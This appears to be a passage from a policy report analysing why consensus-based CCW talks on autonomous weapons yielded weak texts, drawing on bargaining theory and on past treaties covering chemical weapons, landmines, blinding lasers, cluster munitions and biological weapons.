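Some invented numbers show how this works. An attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, and inspectors notice half of the failed attempts. The state that cheats then loses its rewards with a probability of 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.8), or 60 percent. Say that a finished weapon would leave it 10 units better off than the punishment for cheating would, and that trying costs half a unit. The expected gain from cheating is (0.2 × 10) − 0.5, or 1.5 units. The rewards for compliance must then be worth at least 2.5 units, because 60 percent of 2.5 is 1.5. Without any monitoring, the figure would be 7.5 units. (The full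 model also discounts future gains.)

Inspection therefore has to reach a certain minimum before a deal can hold, but there is also a maximum. If inspectors learn too much, their government may do better by attacking, or by building weapons designed to exploit what they found, than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only when the minimum lies below the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

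Coe and Vaynman found the problem in three periods. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its banned weapons programmes, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

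These arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races but does not show how much of the arming happened because of secrecy. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks object to agreements largely because the other side refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy them, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

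Software makes the problem worse. Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons because warships are large and easy to distinguish from civilian ships. Autonomous weapons have features of both. A drone is a physical object, but two identical drones can run different programs, only one of which requires an operator's approval. A software update could remove that requirement after an inspection.

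A 1987 Soviet-American treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to read a neural network's workings directly, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a similar point about data centres. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a prohibited computation leaves no physical trace.

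Inspectors of autonomous weapons would probably need the code, test results and combat records. These would show which targets a weapon recognises and which it misses, and an enemy who knew that could learn to fool it. Software therefore increases the amount of inspection needed to verify compliance while reducing the amount states will accept. Civilian uses add to the difficulty because governments do not want to restrict valuable products along with the weapons that resemble them (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023, *Dual Use Deception*). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) combines these arguments and concludes that general AI arms control is unlikely to succeed, though it gives limits on developing superintelligence a better chance.

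The obstacle is partly political. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military factories for especially powerful new weapons as highly feasible within two to four years, but expects political will and the loss of privacy to be larger barriers.

But states have also signed treaties that they could not properly verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and no state has ever used the chemical weapons treaty's "challenge inspections" of suspected violators, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The lack of inspection did weaken the biological convention, which was notoriously violated. But in the 2024 session that Varella described, Russia and the United States based their objections on existing law and the absence of consensus, not on inspections. The secrecy problem explains why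 a government would doubt that a strict rule could restrain its rivals, but it explains much less well why anyone would oppose the word "reliable" in a text that doesn't provide for inspections.

### Depth and compliance

States can avoid the problem by agreeing on rules that ask for little and so hardly need checking. This makes a good record of compliance hard to interpret, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars who had observed that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

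They compared treaty compliance to the performance of school orchestras. A school board member notices that her district's orchestras make as few mistakes as a rival district's, despite having lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments choose their treaties too, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect to see broken. Judging a treaty by its compliance record therefore also requires knowing its depth, meaning how much it demands of governments.

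Deeper agreements generally need stronger enforcement, because the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent reduction, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the general pattern does not.

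Arms control offers some evidence for the argument, because two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks largely let the Soviet Union and the United States carry on with their plans. The first, in 1972, froze both sides' launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at roughly the existing level. The second, in 1979, cut the number of launchers and bombers but left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent.

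Later treaties made deeper cuts. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent, with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that these treaties count against their argument, but suspect that the cuts look deeper than they were because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was gone. That explanation fits the 1987 treaty less well, since the Soviet Union lasted another four years.

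The naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s is evidence to the contrary. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most violations, and they cite a historian who found that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. This seems to conflict with Coe and Vaynman's claim that spies could verify limits on the largest warships. Both may be right if battleships were easy to count but the tonnage of every cruiser was hard to measure.

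Perfect compliance with the eleven guiding principles of 2019 would be weak evidence that they had changed anyone's weapons. The same would be true of any instrument the expert group produces by 2028 if it goes no further than a state that wants no new restrictions would accept.

### What can raise the limit

Underdal accepted that arguments, side payments and political pressure could move a reluctant state's position, though he thought international decision-making usually favours the opponents of new action. In the five-state example, A's limit is twice its wish, plus any side payment and any loss it would suffer for blocking, minus any gain it expects from acting without an agreement.

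| Change | A's limit (originally 2) |
|---|---|
| The others offer a side payment worth 3 units | 5 |
| The others persuade A to want 2 instead of 1 | 4 |
| Being seen to block costs A 1 unit | 3 |

The side payment looks worthwhile for the other four states. If the rule rises from 2 to 5, B gains one unit and C, D and E gain three each, for a total of ten, while compensating A takes three. But the four must have something A values, agree on who will provide it, and trust A to keep its promise afterwards.

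Governments can win over reluctant states with money or by making a concession on another subject, which is called linkage. Neither contradicts Underdal's law, which covers only rules that states consider on their own merits. Hovi and Sprinz describe how European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power stations in the 1980s under a unanimity rule. Britain was the least willing, but it gave way after the other governments isolated it by compensating the countries that had sided with it. This worked in a community whose members had a great deal of other business with one another, and even there it depended on Britain deciding not to hold out.

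Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have less to offer. None of the seven countries that sponsored the proposal to negotiate in 2026 is a major supplier of anything the United States or Russia needs for its defence. Russia might want relief from sanctions, but governments that imposed them over the war in Ukraine are unlikely to lift them in exchange for a weapons protocol. Isolation did not work either, since Russia was reportedly the only state opposing the last drafts in November and still got the wording changed.

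Package deals combine several issues in one agreement, so that each party can concede on the ones that matter less to it. Successful arms limits have often served several purposes at once, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), which uses the 1972 treaty on missile defences as its main example. Supporters of that treaty could all back the same text, although some wanted disarmament, some stability and some an advantage over the other side.

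The expert group's way of working allowed trades of this kind, but to win over a reluctant state, a package has to offer something the state cannot get by refusing. Russia most wanted to avoid new restrictions, and it could do that simply by objecting. The United States wanted more exchanges on how states apply the law, but it could have those without accepting a ban. In the missile defence treaty, each superpower obtained the other's restraint. Only the other leading military powers could offer Russia or the United States similar restraint on autonomous weapons, and they would then face the problem of proving that their software complied.

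In the example, persuading A to want a rule one step stronger raises its limit by two steps, on the assumption that A dislikes a rule that is too strong exactly as much as one that is too weak by the same amount. Persuasion works best on governments that are unsure of their interests or have misunderstood a proposal. It may have helped to move the United States and Russia, which resisted references to human control in 2019, but the phrase they accepted in 2026 may also have been vague enough to be harmless to them.

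Negotiators usually expect positions to converge under consensus as each side makes concessions. Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, studied the expert group using a new dataset and text analysis, and found two obstacles to convergence. Several great powers consistently opposed new rules, and weaker states formed coalitions to increase their influence. Coalitions may hinder convergence because a common position is hard to give up once many governments have agreed on it. In 2024, for instance, sixteen states jointly asked for elements from human rights law, environmental rules and several other fields.

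Blocking an agreement is easier for a state in a closed meeting, where outsiders cannot see who removed a sentence, and easier still when a second objector shares the blame. It is riskier when the other states can take the issue to another forum. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026), published just before the expert group's last session, argued that failure would let supporters of a treaty call the talks deadlocked and look elsewhere, while success would leave them with little bargaining power to persuade others to leave. A reluctant government facing that prospect has reason to accept some text but keep it weak.

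Fear of failure also affects the willing states. Acheson (2021) reports in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that in December 2021 nearly all the delegations that spoke regretted the weak mandate but were prepared to let it pass. She described them as forced to accept "something rather than nothing". Austria's delegate said this logic was not very convincing when the matter was so urgent. The American delegate replied that disappointment is not failure, and that multilateralism means continuing to work until there is consensus.

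In the five-state example, B, C, D and E all prefer a rule of 1 to no rule, so A has no reason to believe them if they threaten to walk out. The threat becomes credible only if they would lose something by accepting a weak rule, such as several years or their chance to negotiate elsewhere. They would then have a minimum of their own, and if it were above 2, the talks would end without an agreement. Austria's objection suggested that a weak mandate did involve such a loss. But no one, including Austria, blocked the mandate in 2021, and in November 2026 the supporters of a treaty again accepted the weaker text.

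## Why do more years of talks not bring a stronger text?

Diplomats who defend long negotiations expect repeated meetings to bring governments' positions closer. Delegates learn which demands matter most to other governments and concede points that matter less to their own, expecting the same in return. Under consensus they have another reason to compromise, because no text is adopted until every government accepts it.

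States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can punish cheating later. Two countries may leave each other's spy satellites alone, for example, because each could shoot down the other's in return. Political scientists call the importance of these future dealings the "shadow of the future", and many concluded that a longer shadow makes cooperation more likely. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted that a longer shadow makes agreements easier to enforce but argued that it can also make them harder to reach.

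### Holding out for better terms

Before states can keep an agreement, they have to choose one of many possible versions. The longer they expect it to last, the longer they will be bound by its terms, so each has more reason to wait for the other to give in.

Fearon modelled this as a war of attrition. Two states both prefer either of two deals to having none, but they disagree about which deal is better. Waiting costs them both, and whichever gives in first gets the deal it likes less. In one of his examples, winning is worth 1 unit a year, and each year without a deal costs each state 5 units. A government that discounts future gains by 10 percent a year values a permanent gain of 1 unit a year at 10 units in total. In the slowest outcomes the model allows, the average wait in years is 1 divided by the product of the discount rate and the two states' combined yearly cost. Here that is 1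 ÷ (0.1 × 10), or one year. Other numbers give longer waits:

| Yearly discount | Each state's yearly cost without a deal | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 units | 1 year |
| 5 percent | 5 units | 2 years |
| 10 percent | 1 unit | 5 years |

Governments wait longer when they care more about the future, because they have more to gain, and when they suffer little without a deal. If neither state knows how much the other loses by waiting, the one that loses less holds out longer and gets its way. By refusing to settle, it also proves that it loses little by waiting.

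A protocol on autonomous weapons could last for decades, and under consensus a single party could block later changes to it. States therefore have more to gain by holding out for better terms now. A military power that is already building the weapons also loses little from each year without a rule.

But the model assumes that both states want a deal. If Russia would rather have no rule, it has no reason ever to give in. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a state is holding out for better terms or does not want a deal at all. Fearon recounts that the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could have reached with the Soviet Union. Fearon read the evidence differently. In a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American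 arms production forever, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles may have wanted a deal, but later and on better terms.

Fearon also expected states to bargain seriously only over deals they could enforce. He predicted that states that cannot check compliance will discuss how to check it, sign vague agreements, or not bargain at all. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and US Secretary of State Dulles used arms talks mainly to win over public opinion. After six years of talks on banning all nuclear tests, the two governments settled in 1963 for a partial ban that needed no inspectors on the ground. Nobody has yet shown how to inspect a weapon's software reliably, so this prediction seems to fit the talks on autonomous weapons better than the war-of-attrition model does.

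Another limit of the theory is that Fearon's states choose between only two deals, whereas the CCW parties can adjust a text word by word. When many compromises are possible, states may settle at once, although long standoffs can still occur if they are unsure what the others will accept. Fearon also offered broad comparisons rather than a systematic test. He noted that border disputes often drag on for decades, while governments quickly agree on short-lived measures such as a joint intervention in currency markets. He acknowledged that complicated subjects, technical disagreements and the search for support at home also slow negotiations. The political scientist Tingley later reached a similar result in a different way. If a state expects to be in a weaker bargaining position later, valuing the future more gives it a stronger reason to choose a wasteful conflict now.

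### Renewing the mandate

A deadline should limit how long states can benefit from delay. Human Rights Watch (2022) listed the absence of deadlines among the reasons for the CCW's failure, along with the consensus rule and the lack of a common purpose. The parties set a deadline the following year, and in 2026 they met it by producing a set of elements and another mandate.

Trade negotiations suggest why that deadline put so little pressure on anyone. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, as Fearon describes it, governments made their key concessions only when the American president's negotiating authority from Congress was about to expire. Deadlines that negotiators set for themselves did little to draw out final offers. In the Uruguay Round, his next case, governments let even the congressional deadlines pass. The CCW parties set their own deadlines and can extend them whenever they all agree.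 On the last day of the September 2026 session, before the expert group had adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate was already talking about "our future mandate", according to the United Nations transcript.

A blocking state loses very little by renewing the talks. It has to send a delegation to Geneva for about ten days a year, but it keeps its veto and can go on developing weapons. It also avoids most of the blame, because the parties to the CCW can always agree to keep talking, which lets a government refuse a strong text without causing a breakdown. In trade talks, delay eventually helped to produce agreement because it made causing a breakdown more politically damaging. State A in the five-state example would accept a rule of 2 if the alternative were no rule, but if the talks can continue, A can turn down 2 today and still hope for 1 later.

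Renewing the mandate is also better than walking out for states that want a treaty, because it keeps the subject on the agenda and the main military powers in the talks. But the same reasoning applies every time a mandate ends, so a government can make a sensible choice each time and still spend a decade without a rule.

The talks have also involved less negotiating than the number of years suggests. States met formally for ten days a year, or thirty days over the whole 2024 to 2026 mandate. A supporter of the CCW could fairly say that states have never tried continuous negotiation there, but more meeting days would help only if discussion could settle the remaining disagreements. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, after the November conference, its president said the next two years would clarify which weapons humanitarian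 law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. Delegations had been working on much the same question under the previous mandate.

### What changes while delegates talk

The technology advances while the talks continue. In March 2026 the chair of the expert group told Reuters that if governments waited they would be "overtaken by technological developments" (bdnews24, 2026). The same report mentioned concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. In June the ICRC wrote that autonomous weapons were already a reality and spreading fast.

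When governments ban a weapon that does not yet exist, they give up only a future option. Once an army has bought the weapon, a ban also wastes the money and training that went into it and may remove a capability soldiers rely on. Manufacturers also lobby their governments to protect their contracts. The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* warns that governments will lose the chance to set legal limits if they do not act before armies deploy these weapons widely.

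This explains only part of the resistance. Russia and the United States objected to references to human control in 2019, before the full-scale war in Ukraine, so heavy use of these weapons in that war cannot have started their opposition, though it may well make it harder to end. Wider use can also persuade governments that fear the weapons to support a treaty, and support did grow during the last mandate. But under consensus, new supporters do not offset new objectors, because a single objector can block a treaty.

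Wars and changes of government also alter what delegates may agree to. The CCW parties agreed to hold the talks in 2013, the year before Russia annexed Crimea, and the talks have continued through its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A delegate's concession lasts only as long as the instructions behind it, and since the expert group treated nothing as final until everything was, a new government could withdraw an old concession without formal penalty. Longer talks leave more time for that to happen, but also more time for a government that opposes a stronger text to change its position, so whether the extra time helps depends on which change comes first.

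Some technical positions did converge. States had long disagreed about whether identifying a target is one of the functions that make a weapon autonomous. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, consensus on including it began to emerge in March 2026, and states moved on to debating exactly how to describe it. This is useful progress on defining the weapons, but it did not settle what states may do with them.

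### Geith's study of the expert group

Geith tested whether governments in the expert group made the expected mutual concessions. He used a form of rational choice institutionalism, which assumes that governments pursue their own interests within an institution's rules, to study how their bargaining develops over time. He found that several great powers consistently opposed new rules, and concluded that this opposition and the coalitions of weaker states hindered the usual concessions.

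The study found that the great powers have consistently opposed the majority's position, which gives no reason to expect a few more years of talks to close the gap. It came out in February 2026, before Russia and the United States accepted the phrase "control and human judgment", but governments read that phrase so differently that accepting it would be only a small exception to the pattern.

The claim about coalitions is harder to establish because the study covers only one forum, with no comparison to similar talks in which weak states acted alone. Coalitions may have made positions more rigid, but governments may also have formed them because the great powers were not changing their positions. So even if the first finding is correct, looser coalitions might not have brought a stronger text.

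Inferring positions from public statements is also difficult because a delegation's words show what it asks for but may not show what it would accept. A government holding out for better terms can give the same speech as one that wants no rule at all. A state may also demand a strict ban because it knows Russia will block the ban. States that say little leave even less evidence, and the closed-door session of September 2026, when the text apparently changed most, left no public statements to analyse.

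A team from the University of Halle gave delegations a closed questionnaire at the March 2026 session, according to ACGO (2026). Fixed questions make it easier to compare countries, and a questionnaire can include those that rarely speak, although a diplomat may tick the official answer. Confidential interviews can uncover doubts that governments do not voice, but readers cannot check what was said.

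### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Long talks under consensus can end in a strong text, as they did with the ban on chemical weapons. On 3 September 1992 the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva negotiating body that then had 39 members, agreed on the 190-page treaty, according to IELR's *Agreement to Ban Protection, Use & Stockpiling of Chemical Weapons Is Reached* (1992). The treaty requires states to destroy their chemical weapons, opens civilian chemical plants to inspectors, and lets any party request a challenge inspection of a site in another country.

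The talks on chemical weapons lasted much longer than those on autonomous weapons. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), by the chair of the negotiations, dates the first discussions of a complete ban to 1961 and the formal negotiating mandate to 1983. By 1974, thirteen years after discussions began, the Soviet Union and the United States had only agreed to work on a joint proposal, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

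The chemical weapons talks followed a procedure similar to the expert group's. In 1980 the negotiators received a mandate only to define the issues, and by 1984 they were working from a rolling text that recorded both agreement and disagreement, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. But in 1984 the conference told them to begin "elaborating" a ban, while the CCW parties used that verb in 2026 for an instrument that may not ban anything.

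Years of meetings did little to settle the hardest passages. Delegations left the bracketed wording on herbicides and on riot-control agents such as tear gas untouched for a long time, and came close to consensus on it only in the last week before the chair issued his draft in June 1992.

By then both superpowers had changed their positions. When the United States presented a draft treaty with on-site inspections in 1984, the Soviet Union dismissed it immediately. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory challenge inspections that states could not refuse, and that October his government showed foreign diplomats its munitions at the Shikany military site. FAS reports that in June 1990 the two presidents agreed to stop production and cut their countries' stocks to 5,000 tons each by 2002, with inspectors present. The chair said further concessions in the summer of 1991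 had made the ban complete and equal for all states.

The treaty arguably required less change than it appears to, because the two main owners had already decided to give up most of their weapons. But it went further than their 1990 agreement, which let each of them keep thousands of tons, by banning the weapons entirely, applying the ban to every state that joined, and sending inspectors into their chemical industries.

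The chemical industry had less to lose from a weapons ban than arms manufacturers have now. Most chemical companies earned their money from civilian products, so inspections threatened them mainly with disruption and the loss of trade secrets, whereas a company that makes autonomous weapons could lose the product itself under a ban. The United States tested inspection procedures at a private chemical plant in February 1989, and the Soviet Union and others later ran similar trials. The draft treaty included a graduated system of industry checks and an annex on protecting confidential information.

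Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran gave governments another reason to act. According to NACWC, the talks gained new momentum in 1984, when the UN Secretary-General announced that Iraq had used them. Nonproliferation E-Learning, a teaching site, also attributes the faster pace of the late 1980s to the attacks. But the treaty took another eight years after 1984, and the chair saw real urgency only from 1991, the year of the Gulf War against Iraq and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Horror at the attacks probably helped, but it did not bring agreement while the superpowers were still at odds.

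Even at the end of the talks, the negotiators had to satisfy Russia, a reluctant owner of the weapons. They gave it flexibility in carrying out the ban but kept the ban complete. In February 1992 Russia's foreign minister said his country might not manage to destroy its stocks within ten years and wanted to convert some weapons factories to civilian use. Delegations had long agreed on the ten-year limit and on destroying every factory. The June draft kept the ten-year duty rather than moving the deadline to fifteen years, but it allowed Russia a slower start and let all the parties decide together whether to grant an extension and on what conditions. It also permitted factory conversion in cases of compelling need, under strict inspection.

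Challenge inspections required a similar bargain. Some delegations wanted to give an inspected state only a few hours to prepare, others wanted 144 hours, and one suggestion was six months. The June draft allowed up to 48 hours in normal cases and up to 120 when a state had other secrets to protect. The treaty's executive council could cancel an inspection only within twelve hours, by a three-quarters majority, and if the request was frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. The inspected state therefore had no veto, although the negotiators had needed consensus to write the treaty.

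Long talks do not in themselves make a text weak. The chemical talks went slowly during the twenty-six years that negotiators waited for the Soviet Union to accept inspections, and they reached a demanding treaty within about five years of its change of mind. The earlier work helped, because on most issues the chair only had to write down solutions that delegations had agreed or nearly agreed. This is one case, so it is not evidence of how often long talks succeed, and SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* calls the treaty's entry into force unique in the history of arms control. Governments had also prohibited the use of chemical weapons in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, whereas autonomous weapons have no comparable earlier ban. The expert group's definition and its paragraphs on control could similarly save future negotiators a good deal of time if Russia and the United States come to want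 a rule.

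## What did consensus talks produce for other weapons, and did weak agreements grow stronger?

The CCW parties opened their first review conference in Vienna in September 1995, with landmines and blinding lasers on the agenda. Armies had already laid tens of millions of mines, and many governments considered them indispensable. Blinding lasers were close to deployment, but hardly any army depended on them. The conference adopted a protocol on lasers within three weeks. It finished the protocol on mines on 3 May 1996, after two more sessions.

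### Landmines

The convention's 1980 protocol on mines did not apply to civil wars, where much of the harm occurred. Mexico and 34 other states proposed a complete ban on the production, transfer and use of mines. The European Union wanted binding verification and either no transition period or one much shorter than the conference eventually allowed, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996). China's delegate replied that mines were still an effective means of self-defence for many countries. Pakistan and Cuba also defended their use for national security.

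The text they adopted, printed in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996), regulates how anti-personnel mines work and where armies may put them. Every such mine must contain enough metal to give a detector a signal equal to that of 8 grammes of iron. Mines fired from artillery or dropped from aircraft must destroy themselves, and must have a backup feature that disables them if self-destruction fails. Of every 10,000 such mines, the text allows up to 1,000 to remain intact after 30 days, but no more than 10 to still work after 120 days. Hand-laid mines must meet the same standard unless they are inside a fenced and marked area under military watch.

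The decisive clause, in the technical annex, let a state that could not comply immediately put off the main requirements for its existing mines "for a period not to exceed 9 years from the entry into force". Switzerland's delegate calculated that the standards would not fully apply for 11 or 12 years, because the protocol would first take two or three years to enter into force. Mexico's delegate said that the deferral legitimised the use of millions of stockpiled mines for at least a decade. He also objected that the self-destruction rules would get rid of cheap mines and encourage expensive ones.

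In a message to the conference, the UN Secretary-General described the protocol as "the common denominator of all States parties". That description fits the transition period well, since Australia's delegate said that a small number of states had made it a precondition for agreement. Belgium's delegate said that his country had accepted the text only to keep the conference from failing. The description fits the lack of a ban less well. The conference's president said that the number of states in favour of a ban was growing but that a majority probably still opposed one. Without the consensus rule, the conference might have adopted a shorter transition and some form of verification, but probably not a ban.

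The least willing state also changed from clause to clause. India wanted to keep mines to defend its borders, yet it proposed banning them in all civil wars, ending all transfers, and prohibiting mines that armies scatter from a distance. Cuba also wanted a complete ban on scattered mines, but other delegations resisted that, and India's proposals did not win consensus. When a different government sets the limit on each clause, the whole text can end up weaker than any of those governments would have written alone. The five-state example in this report does not capture this effect because it uses a single scale.

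Some of the wording left room for disagreement about what the parties had accepted. Scattered anti-vehicle mines needed a self-destruction or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". China stated on the day of adoption that, in its view, this clause did not prohibit scattered mines without such a mechanism. The definition of an anti-personnel mine covered only mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person. Germany stated, for itself and 19 other states, that the word was there to exclude anti-vehicle mines with anti-tampering devices from the definition.

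The protocol did change some governments' behaviour. Pakistan's delegate said that his country had frozen a programme to produce scattered mines that would not have met the new standards, and had ordered an end to the production of undetectable mines. China announced that it would stop exporting anti-personnel mines that fell short of the standards, even before the protocol entered into force. These are the governments' own statements, but they concern actual weapons programmes and sales, so the agreement had some depth.

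The nine-year transition ended on 3 December 2007, and it is less clear what happened then. Speaking for Human Rights Watch, Hiznay (2008) said in *Statement on General Observations, 10th Annual Conference of States Parties* that China, Latvia, Pakistan and Russia had used the deferral for detectability, and that Belarus, China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine had used it for self-destruction. According to Hiznay, governments disclosed very little about whether they had met the standards, and no other party asked them. The verification that the European Union demanded in 1996 would have addressed this problem.

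By 2008, 82 of the 1996 protocol's 92 parties had also joined the separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so the protocol's rules on those mines mattered in practice for only ten countries, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia has since used anti-personnel mines widely, and India, Russia and South Korea seem to have kept their capacity to produce them, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*. Neither use nor production in itself breaches the protocol, because it limits these mines without banning them.

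### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances, guide munitions and damage the sensors of enemy vehicles, but lasers can also blind the people inside. Sweden and Switzerland began to press for a ban in 1986, and between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four expert meetings on the medical, psychological, technical and legal consequences of blinding soldiers. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), which compares campaigns against three kinds of weapon, credits this expert work with building support among governments.

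The United States resisted a protocol on blinding lasers until late in the process. In January 1995 its delegate Michael Matheson told a preparatory meeting that "we do not believe that such a protocol is advisable", because the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit (Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). Nine months later, after adopting a national policy of not using blinding lasers, the United States was among the leading supporters of a protocol.

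The protocol had also become narrow enough for the United States to accept. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device, while Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind. They settled on the American version in a closed meeting. Article 1 bans the use of any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, whether that is its "sole combat function" or only one of several. It also bans transferring such weapons to anyone.

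The protocol does not cover blinding that happens as a side effect of the legitimate use of lasers, including lasers aimed at optical equipment. Even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina responsible for fine detail, according to FAS. Armies must take feasible precautions against such injuries, but lasers that only temporarily dazzle people are still lawful. The ban also protects only "unenhanced" vision, so it does not cover a weapon designed to blind someone looking through binoculars. Because the protocol measures disability using both eyes, a soldier who lost the sight of one would not count as permanently blind. The parties may also develop, produce and stockpile weapons they have agreed not to use.

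A ban based on what a weapon is designed to do also has a loophole, since a government can claim that its weapon has another purpose. The expert group's 2026 description of autonomous weapons avoids this by not including a purpose test, but the description does not itself prohibit any weapons.

Rosert and Sauer call the protocol a remarkable achievement. It remains the only complete ban on a weapon to come out of the CCW, and the parties adopted it before armies had put the weapons into general service, although some variants had already appeared on the battlefield. Campaigners found blindness easy to explain because most people already fear it. The harm of autonomous weapons is harder to explain because many different weapons can operate autonomously and they leave no characteristic injury.

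The military side of the bargain probably mattered at least as much. The text let armies keep the lasers they valued and banned a use that few of them depended on. In terms of the five-state example, the other governments did not have to pay the United States or isolate it, because they reduced what the rule required it to give up. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* attributes much of the impetus behind earlier preventive bans, including this one, to Russia and the Soviet Union. Rosert and Sauer, by contrast, credit Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC with most of the early work. In either account, no major power was still holding out by October 1995.

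A similar bargain would be difficult for autonomous weapons. Separating lasers that blind from lasers that measure distance is possible because armies want the distance-measuring lasers much more. But some of the governments that resist limits on autonomous weapons want the ability to attack without waiting for a person, which is what the limits would restrict.

### Explosive remnants and cluster munitions

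In 2003, CCW states adopted a legally binding protocol on explosive remnants of war, meaning shells, bombs and grenades that failed to explode or that armies left behind. It entered into force in 2006, and press reports that the CCW has made no law for thirty years overlook it. The party that controls an area after the fighting must clear the remnants there. Armies must also record where they used explosive weapons so that others can find what is left, but only "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". The protocol does not restrict any weapon, which helps explain why the major military powers could accept it.

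Cluster munitions are one of the largest sources of such remnants. Each one opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets, some of which do not explode until a farmer or a child touches them. Supporters of strict rules failed to get them through the CCW in 2006, so they negotiated a ban outside it and completed it in 2008. The main producers and users did not join the ban and kept working on a protocol in the CCW.

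The draft that reached the November 2011 review conference would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1 January 1980. Newer ones would have remained lawful if they had a low enough failure rate or one safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism for unexploded bomblets. States could have delayed the requirements for newer weapons by up to twelve years. The draft's structure closely resembled that of the 1996 mines protocol, which also set technical standards instead of a full ban and gave governments with old stocks a long transition.

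The United States, China, India, Israel and Russia supported the draft. The United States argued that it would take a huge number of old weapons out of use in countries that would not join the 2008 ban, including much of the US stock. This was a serious argument because those countries owned most of the world's cluster munitions and had no other binding limit on them.

About fifty states declared the text unacceptable, and the conference ended without a protocol. Many of them had already joined the ban, so the draft offered them no new protection from one another. They also feared that it would give users of cluster munitions a treaty to cite in response to criticism. Some doubted that the safeguards worked. Israel had used bomblets with a self-destruction mechanism in Lebanon in 2006, and clearance teams found far more of them unexploded than expected from the manufacturer's tests.

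The draft fell below the minimum that the fifty states would accept. Unlike the willing states in the five-state example, they could credibly refuse a weak rule because they would still have the 2008 treaty. In November 2026, supporters of limits on autonomous weapons were in a much weaker position because they had no treaty of their own.

It is hard to say whether they were right to refuse. Russia has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and no treaty obligation specific to these weapons binds it. The 2011 protocol would have removed the oldest munitions but left Russia free to use newer ones with a safeguard and, for much of the transition, older ones made after 1980. Still, civilians in Ukraine might have been better off if the countries outside the strong rule had been bound by a weak one rather than none.

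### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is broader than the laser protocol. Each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban covers agents that nobody had discovered in 1972, and it applies in the laboratory as well as on the battlefield.

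The Biological Weapons Convention is weak on enforcement. An early British proposal included international investigation of suspected violations, but the Soviet Union had long opposed inspectors on its territory. The final text allows a state that suspects a violation to "lodge a complaint with the Security Council", where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members could veto any action. The United States accepted this partly because it had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and expected to lose little. The Soviet Union signed and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which the Russian president acknowledged in 1992.

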